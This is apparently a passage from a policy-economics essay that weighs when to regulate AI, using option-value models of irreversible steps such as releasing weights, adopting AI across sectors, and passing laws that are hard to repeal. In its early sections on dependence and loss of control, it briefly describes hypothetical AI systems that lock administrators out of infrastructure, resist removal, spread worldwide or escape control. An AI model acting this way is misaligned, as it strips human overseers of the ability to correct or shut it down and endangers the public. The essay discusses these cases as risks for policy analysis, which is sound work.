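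### Dependence and loss of control

An economy becomes dependent on AI as firms adopt it one by one, let their older systems lapse and stop training people in the skills it replaces. Each firm could switch back at some expense, but an economy in which most firms had switched would need years, and hospitals and power companies could not shut down in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models adoption formally, and in the model some sectors may be unable to return to the old technology after the dangers of the new one become clear. Dependence is therefore partly irreversible, and it becomes more so as adoption spreads. Requiring critical services to keep a manual backup would address this problem more directly than restricting the training of AI models.

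People may be able to reverse some losses of control. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues class as bounded, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. The system resists removal, but people take computers offline and eventually regain control.

An off switch works only on copies that its operator can reach. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to deactivate certain systems safely, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls the practical value of such measures debatable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what governments could do about a hostile system that had already spread around the world: shut down the global internet, send a specialised AI after the rogue one, or set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to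 disable electronics. Each option might fail, and each could itself do great damage. Governments might also lose time finding out what they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was behind it.

### How the step changes the calculation

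An invented example shows how much depends on the step that a legal duty governs. A new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and evidence that settles the question will arrive in a year whether or not anyone uses the model. Offering it as a hosted service brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. If the model is safe, it brings another 100 later. If it is dangerous, it does 30 worth of harm before the company withdraws it. Then

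launch the service now = 10 − 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 100 = 97,

wait a year, then launch only if safe = 0.9 × 100 = 90.

The company should launch, because it can respond to bad news later almost as well as if it had waited. Now suppose it releases the weights instead, with the same benefits. If the model is dangerous, the copies remain in circulation and do a further 1,000 worth of harm:

release the weights now = 97 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −3.

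Waiting is still worth 90, so the company should wait. It could do even better by hosting the model for the first year and releasing the weights only if the evidence is good, which is worth 97. The model and its chance of being dangerous are the same in every case.

The option-value argument therefore strongly supports a duty that applies before weights are released, but only weakly supports one that delays a hosted service. There may be other good reasons to regulate the service. The 30 could include deaths, which are irreversible for the people concerned, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts them.

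People who want to license hosted services because of loss of control also need to argue that running the service could itself lead to an irreversible step. In the example, waiting becomes the better plan if the model has more than a 0.7% chance of escaping control during the first year, at an additional cost of 1,000. That is a small probability, so the claim may well be true of some future model. The developer's ability to withdraw the service does not address the risk of escape. Training and internal use are likewise reversible only as long as the model stays where its developer put it.

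### When nobody is left to learn

A planner who destroys valuable wild land survives the mistake and can learn from it. Suppose there are ten such tracts, either all ordinary or all valuable, and the only way to find out which is to develop one. Using the earlier numbers, developing all ten immediately is worth 300, while developing one and then deciding about the rest is worth 30 + 9 × 80 = 750. Even if the first tract turns out to have been valuable, the planner can save the other nine. Societies have often learned about dangerous technologies this way, through harm to the first victims.

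Human extinction would leave no other tracts and no planner. Information about the danger would then be worth nothing, because its value comes entirely from improving later choices. The gain from learning by experiment, which accounted for most of the 750, therefore exists only if the first failure is survivable, and protection against extinction has to come from what people learn beforehand.

Such a loss is irreversible in both of Sunstein's senses, because it removes every later choice, not just the choice about AI, and destroys something that has no substitute. Druzin and colleagues use a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that includes not only extinction but also the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Under that definition, people might survive but no longer be able to act on what they know.

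Partial losses of control leave some room to recover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as depending on the ability to set goals, and notes that this ability can be damaged without disappearing. A very drunk person can still make decisions, but makes bad ones, such as driving home. Similarly, a government that depended on AI systems for its information could have the authority to change course but a poor sense of when to use it. Later evidence would then be worth less than in the simple models, but would still have some value.

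### If a rival takes the step anyway

All of this assumes that whoever holds back controls whether the step happens, which is often not true of AI. If one country forbids its companies to release the weights of a dangerous model and a company elsewhere releases an equivalent, the first country has given up the benefits of release without keeping the option to prevent it. Loss of control is worse in this respect, since a system that escapes in one country can do harm in all of them. In the wild-land example, waiting stopped being worthwhile once the chance that someone else would develop the land passed about 83%, and critics of unilateral restraint believe the equivalent chance for AI is well above that. Amodei himself describes a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

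Restraint could also do harm, if a careful developer slows down and a less careful one takes the lead.

Supporters of restraint can reply that a delay has value even when the step is inevitable. Suppose a rival will certainly release a dangerous model in six months, causing a loss of 1,000 unless defences are ready. If holding back until then raises the chance of having defences ready by 2 percentage points, the delay is worth 20. This benefit depends on somebody using the time to build defences. Anthropic said what it wanted its six weeks for, but a law that only stopped a release would not improve the defences. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments must begin building their own capacity before the risks are unmistakable, because by then it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

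The other reply is that rivals respond to one another. DeepSeek's new policy is an unusually concrete example. As Liu explains, a DeepSeek model that is weaker than the strongest model anyone can download needs only the ordinary safety evaluation. One that matches or exceeds that model needs further analysis and the approval of an ethics committee, and one that reaches the level of the best models available only through controlled services must also show an ample margin of safety. An American company that releases stronger weights therefore raises the level below which DeepSeek applies its lightest review, while holding back leaves more of DeepSeek's models subject to stricter review.

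The policy is voluntary, and Liu doubts that companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek also still intends to publish weights. But its policy makes it hard to argue that one developer's actions have no effect on the next. American companies have shown signs of caution too. Liu reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company echoed Amodei's call for guardrails. None of this amounts to an agreement, and the companies may simply have faced the same technical problems at the same time.

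A critic of restraint has to show that a rival would take the same irreversible step with a comparably dangerous model, whatever others did, and too soon for anything useful to happen first. Evidence that rivals are close behind shows only part of this, because a company that can build a model may still choose to host it instead of releasing the weights. A supporter of restraint has to say what people would do with the extra time, or give a reason to expect rivals to follow. Both have less to prove when the restraint covers a single step. A country that forbids only the release of the most dangerous weights can let its companies keep training and selling hosted models, so it gives up much less if its rivals do not cooperate.

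## The case for waiting: rules are hard to undo too

Passing a law can also be irreversible. Companies spend money to comply, agencies form around the rules, and legislators may never repeal them even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A government that expects to learn more about AI therefore has some reason to wait, like the planner in the wild-land example.

### Irreversibility on both sides

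Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, noted that cutting pollution involves sunk costs, such as filters for coal-burning power stations. A government that adopts a policy early gives up the chance to learn first whether those costs are necessary. But pollution can also do permanent damage, and preventing it is what he called a "sunk benefit" of early adoption. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects. Ignoring the lost chance to learn biases it towards early policy, while ignoring the sunk benefit biases it against.

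*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) illustrates this with a small model. A government can pay $2 billion today to end the emission of a pollutant, or wait ten years and then decide. Emissions run at 300,000 tons a year, nature removes 2% of the accumulated pollutant each year, and each ton does $20 of harm a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the annual harm from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, with equal odds of each. At a discount rate of 4%, acting now brings benefits of $2.5 billion, so it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test by $0.5 billion.

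Waiting is still slightly better, by $87 million. A government that waits postpones the $2 billion and has an even chance of never spending it, which saves $1.330 billion in present value. Against that, ten more years of emissions do $0.824 billion of harm. If the harm per ton then proves low, the government will let the emissions continue, at an expected cost of another $0.419 billion. Fairly modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

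| Case | Cost saved by waiting ($bn) | Harm added by waiting ($bn) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Nature removes 1% a year, not 2% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Harm will be $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Repeal recovers 90% of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

The case for acting is stronger when natural removal is slower, because the damage lasts longer, and when repealing the policy would stop its costs. In this model, acting now is better than waiting once repeal would recover about 75% of the cost.

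Widening the range of possible harm makes waiting more attractive, even though the worst case gets worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the harm proves high, a government that waited will adopt the policy anyway. Early adoption is a mistake only if the harm proves low, and the lower it is, the bigger the mistake. But the principle holds only if the average harm stays the same and the policy works as well on future emissions in ten years as it does today. An AI catastrophe in the third year of waiting would violate the second condition.

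Pindyck also let the government choose how much to cut, with each further ton costing more than the one before. Waiting was still better when the first ton cost about $4,000 to eliminate, but acting now was better when it cost $1,000. In another model, the government can act at any time and the uncertainty never goes away. Under his main assumptions about the amount of uncertainty, it should act only once the expected benefits exceed twice the cost.

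Later work weakens the impression that waiting is usually better. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, objected that only the sunk cost of policy creates option value in Pindyck's models, not permanent damage. In their own model, society continually decides how much to emit, cannot take emissions back, and has one opportunity to pay for a clean-up. If the clean-up is cheap, society should pollute more in the meantime than it would under an ordinary analysis, because it can fix the problem later, but if the clean-up is expensive, it should pollute less.

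The two effects cancel out at a clean-up cost of about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. Pommeret and Prieur used a cost of $27.28 from a well-known climate model, so they concluded that ignoring both irreversibilities leads to too much pollution. They expect this result to be weaker if society could clean up more than once. In their model, greater uncertainty still delayed the clean-up, but it also reduced emissions beforehand. So even if a government is right to postpone an expensive policy, it could be wrong to leave the activity unrestrained while it waits.

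### Unused authority as an option

Will Rinehart, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, has applied the idea most directly to AI law. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) describes the power to regulate as a real option, which a regulator can use now or keep until there is more information. Rinehart was answering the common complaint that technology moves faster than government. He argues that a widening gap between the two is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise.

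Rinehart answers the objection that the risks are too high to wait by saying that governments already have plenty of tools. He points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with discrimination law, consumer protection and the power to recall products. This is a good answer for the bills he discussed in The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, which were proposals in Texas and Virginia that dealt largely with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, where courts were already hearing cases. It is a much weaker answer for loss of control, which could begin at a developer before any consumer has used the model. On existential risk, he says only that detection matters more than prevention, which is true if people can still stop the danger once they have detected it.

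He also applies only half of Pindyck's result, counting the option that a government gives up by passing a law but not the options it may lose by leaving AI development alone. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, which makes a similar case for regulation in general, concedes that a rule may be worth more than the value of delaying it. It also quotes a point from the legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee that weakens the case for waiting. If a government can repeal a rule that fails, it should prefer the more uncertain of two rules with the same expected benefit, since it can keep the gains and drop the losses. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, accordingly treat AI regulation itself as an investment with options to expand, revise or abandon it. They still advise policymakers to err on the side of caution, because the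 possible harm is so large.

The policy analyst Dean Ball's change of position is a small example of waiting working as Rinehart describes. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball opposed a California bill on frontier AI in 2024 but supported its successor in 2025 because the new "reasoning models" had impressed him. But the second bill was also milder, so new evidence may explain only part of the change.

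### What an early law can sink

Compliance is the most obvious cost, but much of it is not permanent. A company that redesigns its data centres to meet a security rule cannot get the money back, but one that pays staff to write quarterly reports can stop when the rule ends. The International Center for Law & Economics warns of "irreversible regulatory costs" and cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over a decade. Most of that sum is probably recurring expense, and it comes from having many different laws, a problem that a single early law would not create.

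Estimates for the same rule also vary widely. The Biden administration proposed that companies building the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock put the burden at roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies. Rinehart estimated up to 1,140 hours of work per business, according to From the New World's *AI 2027*. Even at $500 an hour, that would be $570,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs to develop. A duty to obtain permission before training could cost far more, because expensive chips might stand idle and a competitor might get ahead.

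Delayed benefits can be a much larger loss. Gans (2024) warns that regulation, or even the prospect of it, could slow AI adoption. Repeal would let adoption resume, but it would not help a patient who died while a treatment was delayed. Winter and Bullock give nuclear power as a precedent. They think regulatory barriers to cheap nuclear energy have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They add that nobody would conclude from this that the nuclear age needed no new laws.

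A law can also give people a reason to defend it. The Texas bill would have set up an AI council with power to issue binding rules, and such bodies rarely recommend that they be abolished. Companies may come to support a rule too. Rinehart notes that they often seek regulation because it reduces their legal risk, and a firm that has already paid to comply may want newcomers to pay as well. ECIPE (2024), a think tank in Brussels, adds that the European Union decides collectively, so its leaders can escape blame for a premature law in a way that leaders elsewhere cannot, which weakens the pressure to fix it.

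The usual evidence that rules persist is an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by the Center for Growth and Opportunity, that 67.4% of American regulations have never been updated. This shows that revision is uncommon, but not that it is difficult, because some of those rules may work well and others may be too trivial to revise. How hard a rule is to undo also depends on its legal form. Officials abandoned the Biden administration's reporting proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A statute is harder to remove because repeal takes another vote of the legislature, and even an expiry date doesn't guarantee that it will lapse. Congress originally set parts of the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, to expire in 2005, then extended them several times.

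American steamboat regulation shows how long it can take to fix a poor first law. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, recounts how Congress passed an act in 1838 after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed about 150 people. The act required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe", and many inspectors had doubtful qualifications. Congress replaced the vague requirements with detailed standards in 1852 and created a national inspection service in 1871. The 1838 act didn't prevent better laws, but it took 14 years to fix the standards and 33 to fix the enforcement. Each revision followed further disasters, including the loss of more than 1,700 people on the *Sultana* in 1865. It is impossible to tell whether Congress would have moved faster with no law on the books.

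### Two definitions that aged

Winter and Bullock, who oppose heavy rules for now, give two examples of definitions that technology overtook. One comes from SB 1047, the bill that Ball opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a means of shutting a model down before they began to train it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied these duties only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. (Adapted versions of such models had their own, lower thresholds.) From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of calculations but, as Inside Global Tech pointed out, not the dollar figure, which would only have risen with inflation.

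In 2024, the two numbers corresponded to models of about the same size, but computing gets cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of 10²⁶ calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. By early 2025, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ calculations for a few tens of millions of dollars. Winter and Bullock point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, its reasoning system.

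This example supports waiting less well than it seems to, even though the definition would have become outdated quickly. As prices fell, the $100 million threshold would have exempted more and more models, so the law would have become too weak rather than too burdensome. Developers that kept spending more than $100 million on their largest models would still have had to comply. The protection lost as the law weakened would also have been missing if no law had passed. The outdated law would have done additional damage only if it had made legislators less willing to pass a better one, and nobody can know whether it would have, because the bill was vetoed.

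An earlier draft of the threshold also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as those above the computing limit, which would have kept the definition up to date. Rinehart objected in AEI's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* that this wording was convoluted and could bring in ever smaller models. Legislators removed it under political pressure, and Winter and Bullock think they added the dollar figure to reassure start-ups. Legislators also responded to objections to the successor bill, SB 53, by removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Opponents of a law tend to distrust flexible definitions because an official could widen them later. The result is a rigid definition that becomes outdated, but this can happen to a late law as easily as to an early one.

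The other example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies feared that digital tape recorders, which made perfect copies, would ruin their sales. Congress required makers of these recorders to pay royalties and to include a system that prevented copies of copies. Winter and Bullock say that personal computers made the act mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

According to the history in the D.C. Circuit's *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies v. DENSO International America* (2020), however, Congress excluded computers on purpose, after consulting an industry that would otherwise have fought the bill. It did so by limiting the act to devices whose main purpose was recording music and to recordings that contained "only sounds". The gap therefore resulted from lobbying at least as much as from poor foresight. The act also did some good at the time, because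 it gave manufacturers and consumers immunity from threatened copyright suits over home taping in return for the royalties.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is evidence that a law gains defenders. In 2014 an organisation representing artists and record companies sued carmakers over dashboard systems that copied CDs onto a hard drive. In 2020, 28 years after the act, the appeals court ruled that it did not cover these systems because their hard drives also held other material. According to Project DisCo's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act*, the reading that the court rejected could have extended the act's fees to laptops and smartphones. The carmakers spent years in litigation, but the act did not stop the technology.

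### Inaction hardens too

Supporters of early regulation reply that doing nothing also becomes harder to reverse. As firms come to depend on AI, restricting it becomes more costly and more people would oppose a restriction. An industry can also shape laws more easily as it grows, and the exclusion of computers from the 1992 act shows how much a large industry can obtain. California legislators had already dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for its stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million.

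Pindyck observed that it is difficult to adopt a new policy as well as to change an existing one. Anyone who argues that a legislature will be too slow to repeal a bad law should also expect it to be slow to pass a good one later.

While one government waits, others may act. ECIPE sees this as a difference between California, which faced no immediate downside from inaction, and the EU, where delay might have let member states pass conflicting laws and split the common market. American states introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, so if Congress waits, states will already have AI laws in place when it acts.

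Some supporters of waiting go further and want laws that prohibit regulation. ICLE cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a model. Under that act, the Federal Aviation Administration could not set safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. ICLE credits this restriction with letting a new industry grow while the agency collected flight data. For AI, ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how developers design and train models.

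The option-value argument doesn't support such a ban, because a government that forbids later rules gives up the choice that waiting was supposed to preserve. The spaceflight law kept part of that choice by making an exception for serious incidents. That exception was reasonable for spacecraft, because regulators can learn from a crash, but it would be much less reassuring for a danger whose first serious incident people might not survive.

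### Comparing acting and waiting

An invented example brings the two irreversibilities together. A legal duty has a sunk cost of 40 and would prevent a loss of 150. The danger is real with probability 0.3. A government that waits will learn for certain whether it is real, but can then prevent only part of the loss. That part is the avertable share, the fraction of a harm that people can still prevent if they start only after they know about the danger. Leaving out discounting,

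act now = 0.3 × 150 − 40 = 5,

wait = 0.3 × (avertable share × 150 − 40).

If the avertable share is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.3 × (120 − 40) = 24, far more than acting now. If the share is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.3 × (45 − 40) = 1.5, so the government should act now. The two plans are equally good at a share of about 0.38.

Now suppose that the government repeals the duty if the danger proves false, and society recovers 30 of the 40. This happens with probability 0.7, so it adds 21 to the value of acting now, raising it to 26. Acting now is then better than waiting, even at an avertable share of 0.8.

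| Avertable share | Recovered if the danger is false | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 26 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 26 | 1.5 |

The general rule is short. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss, a the avertable share, c the cost of the duty and R the part of that cost that society recovers after a false alarm. As long as a late duty would still be worth its cost, acting now is better when

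p × (1 − a) × L > (1 − p) × (c − R).

The left side is the expected harm from acting too late, and the right side is the expected waste from acting on a false alarm.

R accounts for the persistence of rules, because society recovers the 30 only if the legislature repeals the duty. With an avertable share of 0.8, acting now is better only if the chance of repeal after a false alarm is above about 90%. With a share of 0.6, a chance of about 48% is enough. If the chance of repeal is 50% and the share is 0.8, waiting looks clearly better, since it is worth 24 and acting now is worth 15.5.

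But waiting is worth 24 only if the legislature is certain to pass the duty once it knows the danger is real. If the chance of that is also only 50%, perhaps because dependence and lobbying have grown in the meantime, waiting is worth 12 and the government should act now. Counting political friction only against early law would have wrongly led the government to wait.

The choice therefore depends on the avertable share and the recoverable cost, and each side needs to justify the value it assumes. Rinehart's preference for detection assumes a high avertable share. That share depends on whether a warning would come early enough to be useful, and he gives no estimate of it. People who say a legislature can always repeal a mistaken AI law assume a high recoverable cost. That is plausible for a duty to send reports, but much less so for a rule that stops a company from training a model for two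 years.

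## Two ways of learning and the speed of adoption each supports

The avertable share depends on when people find out about a danger, which depends on how they find out. Some evidence arrives with time, however little anyone uses the technology (learning by waiting). Other evidence arrives only as people build or deploy it (learning by use). When learning depends on use, a government that restrains the technology also limits the evidence it gets about the danger.

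Economists who have modelled AI adoption give nearly opposite advice depending on how they assume we learn about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning by waiting and conclude that adoption should be slow. Gans (2024) assumes learning by use and finds that such learning is often a reason to adopt faster (*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*).

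### When time reveals the danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, at some unknown date it will begin to do damage in every sector that uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this event a disaster. Some of those sectors will be able to switch back to the old technology, and the rest will not.

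Society starts with some probability m that a disaster is coming and lowers it as time passes without one. If λ is the rate at which a real disaster would arrive,

change in m per year = −λ × m × (1 − m).

Acemoglu and Lensman start m at 20%, doubling the median estimate of about 10% for existential risk in a survey of AI experts to allow for lesser misuses. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it will take 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, m has fallen to about 8%, after 40 years to 3% and after 60 years to 1%. The hazard rate, m × λ, starts at 1% a year and falls in proportion to m. These figures hold only if a year without a disaster is evidence of safety, which may not be true of an AI system that behaves well until it can resist correction.

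The date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Early adoption therefore teaches society nothing and leaves more sectors exposed. A sector should switch once the gain from switching exceeds the expected loss:

N − O > m × λ × s × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1) × N/(r − g_N)].

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N, s is the chance that the sector is stuck, and r is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from using the new technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck forever, which consists of the old output the sector gives up and the amount by which damage exceeds the new output.

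The paper's calibration assumes that half of the sectors are stuck after a disaster, the discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and D ranges from 1 to 5. The new technology starts level with the old one and grows by either 2.6% or 3.8% a year. Suppose D is 2 in a given sector, the new technology grows at the slower rate, and the sector's output from the old technology is set at 1. In year 20, switching would gain the sector 0.13 against an expected loss of 0.27, so it should wait. By year 30, the gain is 0.20 and the expected loss is 0.18, so it should switch.

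Applying the rule to every sector gives the following path, as long as no disaster occurs.

| Quiet years | Probability of disaster | Sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using a technology that grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

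Adoption is complete after about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth, and most of it happens late. Expected damage is proportional to the probability of disaster, so reducing that probability from 2% to 1% halves the expected damage, just as reducing it from 20% to 10% does.

The length of the wait depends heavily on the assumption that a real disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. If the average were five years, the same rule would allow full adoption after about 21 years with slower growth and 25 with faster growth, because each year without a disaster would be much stronger evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their parameter values are hugely uncertain. Their figures show that a moderate risk can justify a long delay, but are a poor guide to its length.

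### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

From about year 22, fewer sectors should use the new technology if it grows by 3.8% a year than if it grows by 2.6%. In year 30, a sector could produce 72% more with the faster-growing technology than with the old technology, but a sector where D is 2 should still wait.

This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The damage in a stuck sector then grows every year, forever. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth 71 times its current annual amount, and one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times. Adopting the technology a few years later also gives up relatively little of its value, because most of that value lies far ahead when the technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future.

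This result depends heavily on the assumption that a stuck sector can never switch back. If it could switch back after 20 years, the rule would allow full adoption after about 25 years with slower growth and 15 with faster growth, so faster growth would again mean earlier adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Anyone who cites their result as a reason to slow adoption because AI is improving quickly therefore has to argue that the damage would exceed the benefits and last a very long time. An economy that depended on AI might need years to rebuild its older systems, which is closer to the 20-year case than to the permanent one.

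### Why firms adopt too soon

Private firms apply the same rule but count only the damage they bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that firms bear the square root of the social damage, so a firm counts 2 where society loses 4. Firms would then complete adoption after about 30 or 40 years instead of 43 or 59.

Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so social media, a sector that should adopt AI late, would adopt it early.

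A tax on using the technology could correct both problems if the government could set a different rate for each sector. The right tax is the expected damage that the firm ignores:

tax = m × λ × s × (D − damage the firm bears) × N/(r − g_N).

In a sector where society would lose 4 and the firm 2, the tax under slower growth starts at 71% of the sector's output from the new technology and falls to about 12% by year 40. Under faster growth, it starts at five times that output, which amounts to a ban.

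A government that had to charge every sector the same rate could delay adoption but could not change its order. For that case, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox is always better than no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage, provided that sectors differ only in how much damage they would suffer. The regulator has to know roughly which sectors have low potential damage. The European Union's AI Act already sorts uses by risk in a similar way.

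The taxes and the sandbox both apply to the companies that use AI. A bank or a hospital would have to wait, but the developer could keep training stronger models.

### When only use reveals the danger

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately is to "ship product and learn." Gans gives this view a formal basis. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, gives the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

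His model has two periods. In each, full adoption of AI brings a benefit and, if AI is harmful, also does damage. Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, and the probability that AI is harmful is p. If nobody will learn anything, society should adopt AI when the expected damage, 4p, is less than the benefit of 1, which means when p is below 0.25.

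Now suppose that use reveals harm. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted it in the first, so full adoption settles the question. If adoption is also reversible, society can abandon a harmful AI, and adopting fully at the start is worth

1 − 4p + 0.9 × (1 − p).

This is positive when p is below about 0.39. When p is 0.3, society loses 0.2 on average in the first period but gains 0.63 in the second, because it keeps using AI only if AI has proved harmless. Society should therefore adopt AI to learn whether AI is harmful, even though it expects more harm than good at first.

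If adoption is irreversible, the share x that adopts in the first period is stuck with AI in the second. Starting small limits that share, but it also makes society more likely to miss the harm and extend AI to everyone. If AI is harmful, society finds out with probability x and stays at x, or fails to find out with probability 1 − x and expands to full adoption. The value of starting at x is therefore

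x × (1 − 4p) + 0.9 × [(1 − p) − 3p × (1 − x + x²)],

where 3 is the damage minus the benefit. The best starting share, when it lies between 0 and 1, is

x = 1/2 + (1 − 4p)/(5.4p).

At a probability of 0.2, this is about 69%. Society should start with full adoption if p is below about 0.15 and should not adopt at all if p is above about 0.29. (Two formulas in Gans's January 2024 manuscript contain slips and would give 0.61 instead of 0.39 and 94% instead of 69%. The figures here follow from the payoffs he sets out.)

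Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which researchers may discover the harm before the second period whether or not anyone has adopted AI. The table compares the best first-period adoption in each case, assuming this research would detect half of all real harms.

| How society learns | Probability 0.20, reversible | Probability 0.20, irreversible | Probability 0.27, reversible | Probability 0.27, irreversible |
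|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does not learn | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By use | 100% | 69% | 100% | 45% |
| By waiting | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 0.20, how society learns determines whether it should adopt AI across most of the economy or not adopt it yet. Waiting is best if research would detect more than about 37% of real harms. If it would detect fewer, society should adopt fully at once, because the benefits lost by waiting outweigh the value of the information.

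When adoption is reversible, a society that learns by using a technology should always adopt at least as much of it early as a society that cannot learn. When adoption is irreversible, learning by use lowers early adoption from 100% to 69% in an optimistic society and raises it from zero to 45% in a pessimistic one. So "we can only learn by deploying" is a strong argument for launching a hosted service, which the developer can withdraw, and a much weaker one for releasing a model's weights.

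According to Economic Policy's summary of the same model, the reason to pause is to learn about the harms in the meantime. If nobody can learn anything without using the technology, a society that pauses will face the same choice afterwards with the same information.

Gans also recommends investing in ways to limit harm, such as cybersecurity and better sources of trusted information. Such investments reduce the damage experiments can do, but they make learning from those experiments less valuable. At a probability of 0.2 with reversible adoption, the prospect of learning adds 0.54 to the value of adopting fully in the first period. If better defences cut the damage from 4 to 3, it adds only 0.36.

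### How much a small trial can teach

Gans's case for rapid adoption depends on the assumption that learning is proportional to use. Under that assumption, a trial in 1% of the economy would have only a 1% chance of exposing a real harm. If such a trial would instead always expose the harm, then with irreversible adoption and a 0.2 probability of harm, society should start at 1%, not 69%. Starting at 1% would be worth 0.72, compared with 0.43 for starting at 69% under the original assumption.

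In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) similarly argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development, so that people can identify harms while the damage can still be limited. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same idea to a single company considering AI. A pilot costs something, but the company learns how well AI works there and can still decide later whether to deploy it fully. Waiting also keeps that decision open, but the company learns nothing about its own operations.

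Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles build a model of regulation around such trials. They assume that each additional user teaches less than the one before. When uncertainty about the harm to society is low, the developer should release the product to everyone. When it is high, the developer should first test it on a limited number of people. Without regulation, developers test on too many people or skip the test, because they are more optimistic than the rest of society and bear only part of the harm.

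Taxes do not fix this if developers and regulators disagree about the risk. A developer that thinks its product is safe expects to pay little under a law that charges for harm after the fact. A tax in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would then pretend to be worried to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can avoid the problem by capping the number of people in the trial, then approving the product or ordering its withdrawal based on the results. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes.

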